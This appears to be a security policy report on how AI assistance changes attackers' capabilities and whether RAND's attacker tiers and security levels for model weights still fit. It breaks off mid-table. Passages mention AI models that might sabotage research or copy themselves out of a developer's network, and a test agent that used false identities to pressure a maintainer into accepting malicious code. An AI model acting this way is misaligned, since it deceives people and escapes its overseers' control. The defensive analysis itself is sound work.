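Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without AI. Its reconstructed examples of their requests include asking how to check whether the programming language Go was installed on a computer, and what a smiley face typed in punctuation marks meant. A skilled programmer using AI only to save time would have little need to ask either question. However, Anthropic saw the workers' requests, not their workplaces, and relied on public reporting for its statement that such workers held jobs at Fortune 500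 companies.

North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could send. If people with little training can now do the work, or appear to, that limit matters much less.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes similar methods in a group the company calls Jasper Sleet. The workers had AI suggest names to suit an invented nationality and extract the required skills from job adverts. They used a face-swapping program to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to translate messages, draft replies to colleagues and answer technical questions.

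Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found more than 320 companies had hired such workers in 12 months, a 220 percent increase that implies about 100 companies the year before. CrowdStrike attributed most of the workers' success to automating the work of getting and keeping jobs. Some of the increase may come from companies looking harder for impostors, because CrowdStrike can count only those that are found.

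### Getting a job at one particular company

Most applications in the scheme fail. Conant and Tilley linked about 130 identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. At most 10 percent led to another interview, so each identity averaged about 50 first interviews and no more than five follow-ups.

A low success rate is good enough for an attacker who will take any job. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of first interviews lead to an offer. An attacker who gets 50 independent interviews under one identity then has about a 39 percent chance of at least one offer. An attacker who wants to work for one specific AI developer and gets one interview there has a 1 percent chance.

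AI might help with this too. CrowdStrike considered it very likely that the workers used real-time deepfakes in video interviews, and Fortune quotes its warning that one person could plausibly interview for the same position several times with different faces. But repeated attempts at one company give its recruiters more chances to notice something odd, such as the same photograph on two résumés, a mistake Microsoft found.

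The workers have interviewed at AI companies markedly more often since mid-2023. Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably applying to a growing number of vacancies rather than singling out the industry. The interviews show that AI developers are exposed to the scheme, but not that anyone has used it to reach a model's weights. A new employee may have no access to the weights, especially if the developer restricts access to a few people.

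The workers have mainly sought wages, but some have reportedly also stolen data or extorted employers, often when an employer moved to dismiss them. Conant and Tilley expect North Korea's espionage and ransomware units to see the jobs as a way into chosen targets. Software developers often get broad access from their first day, so an impostor may not have to wait long for it.

### When access counts as prior access

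Whether AI has changed these workers' prior access depends on when the attack is considered to begin. If it begins when a worker copies company data, the worker already had a legitimate login, which AI helped them get. If it begins with the false job application, the attacker had no prior access and used the job to get it.

The first description is more useful to a defender. Once the company hires the impostor, its systems treat them as an employee, and controls meant to keep outsiders out no longer help. The impostor also got the job without hacking. The premise that AI leaves prior access unchanged is therefore too strong, at least for access that comes with a remote job.

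The best counterargument is that AI supplied only part of what the scheme needed. According to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), helpers in the target country run "laptop farms", where they keep the workers' company computers, install remote-control software and, where necessary, log in for the workers. One such operation in Arizona allegedly helped place more than 300 people. Investigators exposed it in May 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code came out, so the scheme could work without them.

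North Korea also supplied the workforce and years of experience. A lone attacker with the same chatbot would still need a convincing identity document, a local address and a bank account that could receive wages. AI can help forge the document, but a person has to collect the laptop that the employer posts.

An attacker who applied for a job under their own name would need none of this help. AI could get an underqualified person through the coding test and then do enough of the work to keep the job. The attacker would have real access, and colleagues might notice nothing unusual, since many employees use AI for the same tasks. However, the employer would also have the attacker's real name, address and bank details, which would make the attacker easier to trace after a crime.

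What AI can and can't supply also affects which hiring checks are useful. A remote coding test measures skill, which AI can provide. Conant and Tilley recommend repeatedly checking government identity documents and comparing the worker's stated location with their network address, working hours and payroll bank. These checks test identity and location, so better answers don't help an applicant pass them. They don't help against a person who applies honestly and turns hostile later.

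### Passwords obtained by phishing

Attackers more commonly use AI to gain access through phishing, in which they trick someone into giving up a password or running a program. As with other stolen passwords, success shows the attacker's skill and doesn't change the access they started with.

*Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025) reports an experiment in which 12 members of a security research laboratory received a phishing email written by ChatGPT. Four opened it, and three of those four entered their credentials. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate of 25 percent runs from about 5 to 57 percent. The experiment also had no comparison with emails written by people, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

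Mishra and Varshney compared novices who had AI with those who had only the internet, in a laboratory exercise with 30 participants. AI raised the completion rate for phishing tasks by 400 percent and cut the time by 57 percent. A 400 percent increase means five times the original rate, so the rate without AI can't have been more than 20 percent. In a group this small, that may be only a handful of completed tasks. The result still suggests that AI helps beginners set up a phishing campaign, but it doesn't show whether victims would believe it.

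A higher success rate per email matters most when an attacker has few people to target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of fooling each recipient from 5 percent to 25 percent, and that recipients respond independently.

| Number of people who would be useful to fool | Chance of fooling at least one at 5% each | Chance at 25% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | More than 99% |
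| 200 | More than 99% | More than 99% |

An attacker who can use any employee's password at a large company could expect to get one even without AI, but better emails make a large difference when only five people can reach the model's weights. The calculation overstates the risk if one recipient warns the others. A password may also not be enough if the company requires a physical security key.

Jackson and colleagues list more realistic text, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and a larger volume of messages among AI's effects on phishing, and they also cover AI-enabled countermeasures. A success rate from an experiment with one email reflects little of this, because in practice attackers can try again with a different story and companies can filter messages before anyone sees them.

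### Whether people persist for longer

A patient attacker keeps returning to the same target after weeks of failure. An AI agent that runs all weekend doesn't necessarily show that its owner has this patience, since the owner may simply have left it on.

An agent can still make an attacker keep going for longer without changing the attacker's character. Suppose an attacker continues while qV > c, where q is the chance that another hour brings success, V is the value of success and c is the dollar value of the money and effort that hour takes. If V is $10,000 and c is $50 when the attacker does the work, they give up when q falls below 0.5 percent. If an agent reduces c to $10, they continue until q falls below 0.1 percent.

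AI can also make attackers less persistent by making other targets easier, which gives an opportunist like the FortiGate attacker more reason to move on. Someone who wants a particular model's weights can't switch to an easier target. So AI may make targeted attackers more persistent and opportunists less so. An attacker who can afford to run several agents at once can keep working on one target while trying others.

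Experiments provide little direct evidence on whether AI makes attackers more patient. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that motivation to continue may explain part of the novices' early gains in RAND's trial. Motivation is difficult to separate from skill because people who make progress are more likely to keep trying. Participants had only eight hours, which is too short to measure whether someone would work on a target for a month. When the researchers advise preparing for more persistent attackers, they refer to a "potential threat", so the advice is a warning about what may happen.

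A better test would let participants stop whenever they liked and return over several weeks. Comparing how long participants with and without AI spent on challenges they hadn't yet solved would measure persistence separately from success. The volunteers would still face no danger of arrest.

Running time is easier to price. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $11 an hour, so a month of continuous work would cost nearly $8,000. OC2's budget would cover this, while OC1's would last less than four days. But an intruder trying to stay undetected doesn't need an agent to work continuously. Ten minutes a day for 30 days would cost about $55, plus the cost of servers.

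An AI agent is cheap to run for long periods and doesn't get bored, need sleep or have to give up a day job, which removes one practical limit on an attacker's patience. But the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested finished with each passive target in under an hour, so it never had to decide whether to wait.

### Hidden presence and trust over months

A program that can run for months can't necessarily stay inside a network that long, because defenders may find the intruder at any time. If they have an independent 1 percent chance of finding the intruder each day, it lasts 90 days about 40 percent of the time. At 3 percent a day, that falls to about 6 percent. Working longer hours doesn't improve these odds and may worsen them by giving defenders more activity to notice.

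AI can help with the technical side of staying hidden. According to Microsoft, attackers use it to research ways of keeping a foothold in a victim's system and to judge which are least likely to set off an alert. They also use it to adapt scripts and scheduled tasks to blend in with normal activity. Security specialists call keeping a foothold "persistence", a technical term unrelated to the attacker's temperament. A skilled but impatient attacker might hide a foothold well and then expose it by stealing everything at once.

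The most patient AI-assisted attacker that Anthropic described in August 2025 was probably patient already. This attacker, who had the characteristics of a Chinese state-backed group, spent nine months on targets in Vietnam and used Claude for 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in MITRE ATT&CK. The campaign appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. The attacker also had expertise in several kinds of system, so the case is weak evidence that AI can make an amateur patient. The nine months cover the whole campaign, and the attacker may have spent much less time inside any one network.

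An operator who relies on a commercial model also depends on the company that runs it. In October 2024 Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, before either had sent a request, and the group abandoned the other two. The group continued its campaign, which went on to compromise more than 140 victims worldwide, according to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites. An attacker's response to losing one AI service is weak evidence of its patience if it has other tools.

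The evidence for a change is strongest in building trust with people. An impostor has to attend meetings, answer messages and produce acceptable work for as long as the job lasts, and the North Korean workers used AI for much of this. Anthropic thinks each of them can now probably hold several jobs at once, which would multiply the number of companies where the regime is slowly gaining trust. But these workers were following a government's plan and earning wages, while someone acting alone would need their own reasons to keep up the pretence.

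There is much less evidence about agents building trust by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a test agent used false identities over four days in July 2026 to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Powers that come from a state

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "attackers are illegitimate" among the asymmetries that favour defenders. A company can call the police, ask a court to seize servers and share evidence openly with other victims, while a criminal has to hide from all of them. A state operation avoids part of this disadvantage because it has legal reach, which covers three different powers.

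Legal reach is the power to compel cooperation. A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data, help alter a product or keep the order secret, and can punish the company if it refuses. AI can help a criminal write a convincing imitation of such an order, but it doesn't give the criminal any authority to enforce it. The imitation works only as long as the recipient believes it, and a company that checks and refuses suffers no penalty.

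Lawful interception gives officials access to communications through equipment or procedures that a telecommunications company maintains for that purpose. A hacker who breaks into the company may be able to read some of the same messages, as the attacker in Vietnam perhaps could, so skill can replace part of what lawful interception provides. But the company can remove a hacker as soon as it finds one, whereas it has to keep giving access to officials who have a valid order.

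Both powers usually stop at a country's borders. China can't simply order a Vietnamese telecommunications company to cooperate, which may be one reason a Chinese attacker would hack it. North Korea can shelter its own workers but can't compel an American AI developer to hand over its weights. So the value of legal reach depends on where the target and its suppliers are.

A government's protection from arrest still works when its operators attack targets abroad, provided that they stay out of reach of foreign police. The chance of arrest is P(identified) × P(arrested if identified), and AI mainly affects the first probability. It can help attackers configure hidden infrastructure and maintain false identities, which makes them harder to identify. Suppose attackers have a 20 percent chance of being identified, and police arrest 90 percent of those they identify. The chance of arrest is then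 18 percent. If AI halves the chance of identification, the chance of arrest falls to 9 percent. A government that refuses to hand over its operators reduces the chance of arrest almost to zero, even if they have been publicly identified.

Using AI can also make attackers easier to identify, because AI companies can pass on what they learn from attackers' requests, as Anthropic did when it told the authorities about the Vietnamese campaign. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computer avoid this risk, but doing so doesn't protect them from prosecution if investigators find them some other way.

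Attackers who use AI can still be prosecuted. Okta reports that in January 2025 American prosecutors accused two US residents of running a laptop farm in North Carolina for North Korean workers who had obtained jobs at 64 organisations. AI assisted the scheme, but only the workers had the backing of a state. A low-resource attacker in a country with a functioning police force is in the same position as the two US residents.

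AI gave the suspects in two Japanese cases no legal protection. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in IT on suspicion of using generative AI to create malware, and a court later gave him a suspended prison sentence. In February 2025, police announced the arrests of three teenagers suspected of using ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. These arrests don't indicate how many attackers escape.

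Some criminals are partly protected because they live where the authorities ignore attacks on foreigners. This protection does not depend on AI, but AI may make these criminals more dangerous by giving them skill as well.

The table rates the change in each of the four attributes other than skill. The rating for patience is "unknown" because the evidence covers either agents working for hours or days, or attackers working for months who had state backing or showed signs of it.

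| Attribute | Effect of AI | Best evidence of a change | Best evidence against a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Unchanged | AI lets the same money buy more skill | The attacker starts with no more money and still has to pay an operation's fixed costs |
| Prior access | Partly changed | North Korean workers who seemed unable to code without AI won and kept remote engineering jobs | The scheme also needed a state, false identities and helpers in the target country |
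| Patience | Unknown | Agents can work for days at low cost, and AI may have motivated novices to continue in an eight-hour trial | The nine-month campaign came from an attacker who was probably patient already |
| Legal reach | Unchanged | AI can make an attacker harder to identify | Police and prosecutors have still pursued attackers and helpers who lacked a state's protection |

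## How uneven uplift misplaces attackers in the tiers

An attacker who gains skill but not money, access or legal reach doesn't fit neatly into any of RAND's tiers, because each tier has at least as much of each of these as the tier below. A worked example with RAND's 2024 feasibility scores shows roughly how large the mismatch could be.

### An amateur with professional technical scores

The table lists seven of the 38 attack vectors that Nevo and colleagues scored. The last column is an illustration, not a RAND estimate. It shows an OC1 attacker whose AI tools raise the first four scores to OC3's level and leave the last three unchanged.

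| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | AI-assisted amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Extending illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
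| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The amateur's profile matches none of RAND's columns. Rating them as OC1 understates their ability to exploit software. For example, an OC1 attacker has at most a 20 percent chance of success with zero-days, while the amateur has a 60 to 80 percent chance. Rating them as OC3 fits their four technical scores but overstates their chances of bribing an employee or intercepting communications. The score for planting a job candidate doesn't help to place them, because it is 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3.

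RAND advises picking the tier that fits best. One way is to add up the differences between the attacker's scores and each tier's. On these seven vectors the total is 10 for OC1, 7 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so OC3 fits best. But the result depends on which vectors the developer counts. If the developer also includes RAND's seven vectors for physical intrusion, and AI leaves the amateur's scores on those unchanged, the totals become 10, 7 and 10, and OC2 fits best.

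Giving an amateur OC3's full technical scores is generous, because AI mainly affects ability, only one of the things the scores reflect, and OC3's scores assume up to ten professionals with months to work. Neither the trial by Aguirre and colleagues nor the retest by Sperisen and colleagues measured success against real targets. Many of the conclusions below would hold with a smaller rise, because RAND's rule for assigning safeguards applies once a score passes 1.

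Whether one such attacker is enough to change OC1's scores depends on which member of the tier a score represents. Nevo and colleagues write in one place that a score concerns "a single arbitrary actor" from the tier, and in another that it represents the member most capable of the attack. On the second reading, a single AI-assisted amateur is enough. On the first, the score is roughly an average. Suppose ordinary amateurs succeed with zero-days 10 percent of the time and AI-assisted ones 70 percent, the midpoints of their ranges. The average then passes 20 percent once more than one in six amateur operations uses AI this well.

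### Which safeguards move to a lower level

The table applies RAND's rule twice, first with RAND's own scores and then with the AI-assisted amateur's scores in place of OC1's.

| Safeguards against | Level with RAND's scores | Level with the amateur's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | SL2 | SL1 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | SL2 | SL1 |
| Code flaws in access control | SL3 | SL1 |
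| Extending illegitimate access | SL1 | SL1 |
| Bribery | SL3 | SL3 |
| Planting a job candidate | SL4 | SL4 |
| Wiretaps and eavesdropping | SL3 | SL3 |

Because each level includes the safeguards of the levels below, the change matters most to developers with the least protection. A developer at SL3 already has all three safeguards that moved, while a developer at SL2 lacks one and a developer at SL1 lacks all three.

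The change would also stop organisations from reaching SL1 largely by buying commercial products. Vendors can't patch flaws they don't know about, so protecting against zero-days means exposing less software to attack and adding layers of defence in case one fails. Nevo and colleagues don't require two independent layers until SL3.

The rule also doesn't account for one of the largest changes in the example. The amateur's chance of extending illegitimate access rises from between 20 and 40 percent to more than 80 percent, but the safeguard stays at the same level because SL1 already included one. The rule determines only whether a level needs a safeguard, not how strong it should be. A safeguard that experts chose to stop weak attackers may therefore be too weak to stop this amateur, even if it is at the right level.

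A newer RAND study gives some idea of how scores can shift while the tiers stay the same. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, but kept the tier definitions unchanged. The experts consulted for the study rated software supply chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises outside code that the target uses, as feasible even for OC1. In 2024, OC1 had scored only 1 on the nearest equivalent.

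AI may not be the reason for this difference. The two studies consulted different experts about different assets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks mainly to failures by defenders. Their experts also rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for every tier, including amateurs, who scored only 1 for bribery in the other study. The ratings are compatible because an employee can give away ideas in a casual conversation, but not terabytes of weights.

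### Why the tiers stop forming a ladder

The AI-assisted amateur alone doesn't break the cumulative order on these seven vectors, because their scores are never below OC2's or above OC3's. If they were the only new kind of attacker, RAND could add a tier between OC2 and OC3.

Attackers can't be ranked in a single order when they are uneven in different ways. Suppose a small gang without AI has OC2's technical scores but also has the money and contacts to bribe people as successfully as OC3. The gang scores 2 on zero-days and 4 on bribery, while the amateur scores 4 on zero-days and 1 on bribery. Neither belongs above the other, because each is better at something. Giving each attacker a single number would either rank one higher or make them equal, and both results are wrong for at least one vector.

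The tiers stop being in order even sooner if one compares resources instead of scores. An OC2 operation has more money, time and infrastructure than the amateur, but it is worse at finding software flaws. A developer who moves the amateur up to OC2 or OC3 overstates the amateur's money and infrastructure.

A further improvement in AI would make the problem worse. Suppose it raises the amateur's score on zero-days from 4 to 5. The amateur would then exceed OC3 on zero-days but still be less capable than OC3 at bribery. The lowest tier at least as capable as the amateur on every vector would be OC4. To be certain of covering this attacker, who has $1,000 and improved on only one vector, a developer would have to plan for the standard operations of a leading intelligence agency.

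Researchers who build on the tiers can inherit the assumption that attackers' skill, budget and other attributes rise together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) has nine risk models, each combining a tier, a type of target and a method of attack. It uses RAND's tiers to classify people as well as operations, so an "OC3 actor" is someone who would carry out operations up to OC3. It omits combinations judged unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This kept the number of models manageable, but it excluded some of the attacks for which a rise in skill alone might matter most.

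The nine models did not consistently show whether AI helps low or high tiers more. With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk rose for OC3 ransomware attacks on small companies and fell for those on large ones. If these estimates are right, an attacker's tier is a poor guide to how much AI helps them. But the evidence is weak, because most of the estimates came from language models role-playing experts. Murray and colleagues think the fall was partly because the language models' ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

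Defenders can also misjudge an attacker's tier when they infer it from what they observe. BeInCrypto's *AI Is Handing Hackers Tools That Once Belonged to Elite Attackers* reports that, among the accounts Anthropic banned, the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Defenders can therefore learn little from a long list of techniques about who is behind an attack, and even less about how much money the attacker has.

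### More attackers and more attempts

RAND's scores apply to a single operation, but a developer may face many, especially from the lowest tiers. If a tier scores 1 on a vector, RAND's rule requires no safeguard against that tier on that vector, even though each operation may have a 10 percent chance of success.

AI may raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. The table compares the two effects, assuming that attempts are independent and using the midpoints of the ranges for scores of 1 and 2.

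| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

The total number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, and AI may affect these differently. In Murray and colleagues' models, attempts per attacker never contributed most to the change in risk. The simulated experts explained that more attempts make police detection more likely and require infrastructure that attackers lack. AI doesn't remove either limit, so total attempts may grow mainly because more people try. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, so this is a plausible hypothesis more than a finding.

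Cheaper attacks also change which targets attackers try. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a lower cost per target would expose smaller organisations that sophisticated attackers used to ignore. Attackers could also try more of a large organisation's exposed systems.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for attacks on five unrelated companies but not for five attacks on the same defence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the defence has the relevant weakness, and each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time if it does. A single attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. Five attempts have a 49 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 83 percent if they were independent, and more attempts cannot raise the chance above 50 percent. Attackers who use the same AI model may also try the same ideas, and defenders may block a method after they see it once.

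Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier, as when an agent in RAND's retest built on another model's progress. Murray and colleagues note that once an attacker has found a way to move between machines, reusing it may make the next move more likely to succeed. A large number of attempts may also weaken the defence, since Irregular warns that analysts who investigate alerts by hand can become overwhelmed.

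The shared weakness is probably the most important of these effects for a developer with one well-defended model. A hundred amateurs who all look for the same flaw add little risk if the flaw isn't there, but they add much more if their agents search different parts of the system, because each part may have its own weakness.

### An employee with an agent

OC3 was an awkward tier even before AI, because it combines skilled criminal groups that lack access with less skilled insiders who have it. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes every measure needed against either group.

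OC3's column of scores may not describe any single attacker in the tier. If each score represents the member most capable of that attack, the score for zero-days probably comes from a criminal group, while the scores for some other vectors may come from insiders. Being in the same tier as a criminal group doesn't make a disgruntled researcher good at finding zero-days.

An AI agent might let one employee combine the strengths of both groups. Suppose a theft has two independent steps, reaching the system that holds the weights and then defeating its technical protections. The chances in the table are invented.

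| Attacker | Reaches the system | Defeats the protections | Completes the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Employee without AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Employee with an agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The employee with an agent does no better at either step than the best existing member of OC3, so scores based on the most capable member would not change. But the employee's chance of completing the theft is four times as high with the agent as without it. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that scoring vectors separately leaves out an attacker's ability to chain them, and here the whole increase comes from having both abilities in one person.

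Criminals could already get this combination by bribing an employee. At an average technology company, OC3 attackers have a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding. But bribery requires both sides to find each other, agree on a price and trust each other not to go to the police. An employee with an AI agent needs no accomplice, so nobody can inform on them and there is no payment to trace.

All of this is inference, since there is no recorded case of an ordinary employee using an agent to steal a model's weights. The nearest examples are the North Korean IT workers, but they had a state behind them and mainly wanted wages.

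The risk may also be smaller than the table suggests. An employee is easier to trace than an anonymous hacker, and some SL3 controls, such as requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, work regardless of how skilled the insider is. Other controls are more vulnerable. An employee who could never have found a flaw in SL3's narrow software interface to the weights might now have an agent look for one. The company can restrict outside AI tools on its network, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants with broad access might reveal information to staff who aren't authorised to see it. In that case AI would increase an employee's access as well as their skill.

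AI assistance could affect security policies that don't cover insiders above a certain level of sophistication. Anthropic, for example, doesn't claim that its ASL-3 protections stop sophisticated insiders. That exclusion applies to few people if sophistication takes years to acquire. If an AI agent can supply that sophistication, more employees could fall outside the protections without any change in the policy.

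### Two planning errors

A developer that uses RAND's levels to plan for an AI-assisted amateur will either leave some attacks without a safeguard or pay for safeguards it doesn't need against this attacker. The table applies RAND's original levels to the seven vectors in the worked example.

| Level the developer chooses | Vectors open to the amateur that have no safeguard | Vectors with a safeguard on which the amateur scores only 1 |
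|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 3 | 0 |
| SL2 | 1 | 0 |
| SL3 | 0 | 2 |
| SL4 | 0 | 3 |

When an attacker matches one of RAND's columns, the level with the same number has zeros in both columns by construction, but no level has zeros in both for the amateur.

The first error is too little protection against technical attack at the low levels. A developer makes it by concluding from an attacker's $1,000 budget and lack of infrastructure that SL1 is enough. The largest AI companies are less likely to do this with their best models because they already plan for stronger attackers. Their suppliers and smaller developers are more exposed. For example, the criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed against Anthropic but had already broken into an AI industry vendor.

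Large developers have still faced criticism for setting security targets too low. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, researchers who wrote RAND's 2024 report objected that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. They warned that AI would increasingly empower attackers with few resources. Google DeepMind has since raised its standard to "Security Level 2+". Whether that is enough against AI-assisted amateurs depends on which SL3 technical safeguards it includes, such as protections against code flaws in access control.

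The second error is paying to defend against abilities the attacker lacks. A developer might move from SL2 to SL3 because they hear that amateurs now hack like crime syndicates. By a rough sorting, only three of the 14 vectors that SL3 adds mainly involve flaws or weak points in login and access control software. Five depend mainly on physical presence, interception or relationships with people, including bribery and wiretaps. The other six are mixed. AI-assisted amateurs are a good reason to buy safeguards against the first three vectors, but a poor reason to buy safeguards against those five.

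The waste grows at higher levels. For weights, SL4 includes protection against eavesdropping on the storage system, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework for protecting know-how, the first two levels cause little disruption, the third imposes noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth are likely to reshape how the organisation works, with shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights. IFP estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

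Some of this spending is useful even against an amateur. Nevo and colleagues point out that controls on insiders also help against hackers who have taken over an employee's account or device, and the amateur in the example is good at extending that kind of access. A developer may also still need SL3 or SL4 to defend against crime syndicates and foreign intelligence agencies.

A company with a fixed security budget can make both errors at once. If it pays for integrity tests and investor vetting before it has reviewed the code of its access control system, it is preparing for a spy while an amateur with an AI agent may be able to get in. Underestimating the amateur is harder to correct, because the company can cancel an unnecessary vetting programme but can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

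## Whether attacker tiers can be repaired

There is a good case for keeping attacker tiers despite AI-assisted amateurs. The tiers are simple, companies already know them, and some of the problems may come from careless use. Most of these arguments are partly right, and where they fail affects which repair makes sense.

### Moving the attacker up a tier

RAND's tiers classify operations, so AI-assisted amateurs arguably pose no problem for them. If an amateur with an agent can do what ten professionals could do, the operation belongs in OC3. This is a fair reply to anyone who assigns tiers by an attacker's training, and it fits RAND's wording, which requires only that an operation be comparable to the one described.

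The reply works when AI replaces everything the ten professionals would have contributed. But ten professionals with $1 million and several months can also pay bribes, and an AI agent doesn't give the amateur money for that. In the worked example, the amateur matched OC3 on software flaws but only OC1 on bribery and wiretaps. Moving the operation up to OC3 therefore corrects the scores for software flaws but makes those for bribery and wiretaps wrong.

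### Whether readers adapt the scale

RAND anticipated some of this criticism in its 2024 report. It calls the scale a simplification and the scores current estimates, and asks readers to adapt their plans where a tier doesn't fit. The tiers would do little harm if everyone followed this advice, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the SL5 Task Force's draft requirements for the highest security level. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres. The standard's description of the main attackers copies RAND's OC5 definition almost word for word, including the headcount and budget, and makes no allowance for what AI might add.

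Copying an attacker tier's definition into a security standard does the least harm at the top of the scale, because an OC5 operation already has skill, money, access and state powers. A standard for SL2 that copied the OC2 definition would be more likely to mislead its readers.

Thiergart and colleagues also consider a threat beyond the tiers. AI models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's network, which they call a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model could have a lot of skill and real access, but no budget and no state behind it, so it doesn't fit any of the five tiers. The task force's draft contains no safeguards specific to this threat, although later versions probably will include some.

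RAND's later study, on protecting the know-how behind AI models, made larger changes but kept the same tier definitions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack vectors, collected new feasibility ratings, and let developers choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

They held their expert workshop in May 2025 and say the assessments will need revisiting as AI improves. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete kept growing at the rate AISI estimated, it increased about twelvefold between the workshop and October 2026.

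The new ratings are also hard to compare with the old ones. In 2024, each score stood for a range of probabilities that an attack would succeed. In the later study, experts gave yes-or-no judgments of whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If nearly all the experts think an attack is feasible but would usually fail, the later method could produce a 5 where the earlier one would produce a 2. A higher score in the later study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have improved.

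Developers adapt the levels too, as Google DeepMind did with "Security Level 2+". Its adaptation, like RAND's later study, changes the safeguards but doesn't rate an attacker's skill separately from the attacker's resources.

### If every attacker gains

States can use AI too, so the order of the tiers might stay the same even if every tier becomes more capable. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI agents will greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve, mainly by easing the shortage of expert staff. He names two other constraints: the difficulty of predicting an operation's effects and complex rules about classified information. He expects AI to change all three by different amounts. The state-backed group GTG-1002 has already used an agent for most of its tactical work.

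Preserving the order of the tiers isn't enough to keep the security levels useful, because RAND's rule for assigning safeguards uses the scores themselves. Suppose AI adds one point to every score below 5. No tier overtakes another, but OC1 now scores at least 2 on all 38 attack vectors. The rule then requires a safeguard against every vector at SL1, including a military takeover, even though AI won't give amateurs an army.

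The scores also stop at 5. OC4 and OC5 already score 5 for finding and exploiting zero-days, so the table can't show any further gains by states. If amateurs also reached 5, they would appear as good at this as an intelligence agency, even if the agency had improved just as much.

### If defenders gain as well

AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Research on using AI to write more secure code ranked fifth in importance.

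The table uses invented numbers to show how a defender could cancel out an amateur's gain by removing weaknesses.

| Who uses AI | Chance that the weakness is present | Chance that the amateur exploits it if present | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 80% | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| Attacker only | 80% | 80% | 64% | 4 |
| Both sides | 20% | 80% | 16% | 1 |

In the last row, RAND's original score of 1 is correct again, but only for a developer that has fixed its flaws. RAND's published score is for an average technology company, so it should fall only when such companies have fixed theirs too.

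That may take a while. IFP expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate before installing them on important systems. The same essay reports that the share of companies with AI-powered security management rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. That is fast, but a company that buys such a product hasn't necessarily fixed its flaws. Gekker and colleagues also warn that AI-generated code can put vulnerable software into use faster.

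Defenders' gains are also uneven. Better code makes software harder to attack but doesn't stop an employee from taking a bribe. If AI strengthens both attack and defence mainly in software, the amateur may be no more dangerous than before to a developer with good tools, while a developer without them faces a much more capable attacker. RAND's table would show both developers the same score.

### What it costs to aim too high

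The security levels are cumulative, so a developer that plans for a stronger attacker than it faces wastes money but stays protected against the weaker one. Higher levels also have more redundancy, since RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Suppose a developer thinks an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer, but AI has raised that chance to 60 percent. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all n of them is qⁿ, where q is the chance for one layer.

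| Level | Layers | Chance the developer expects | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
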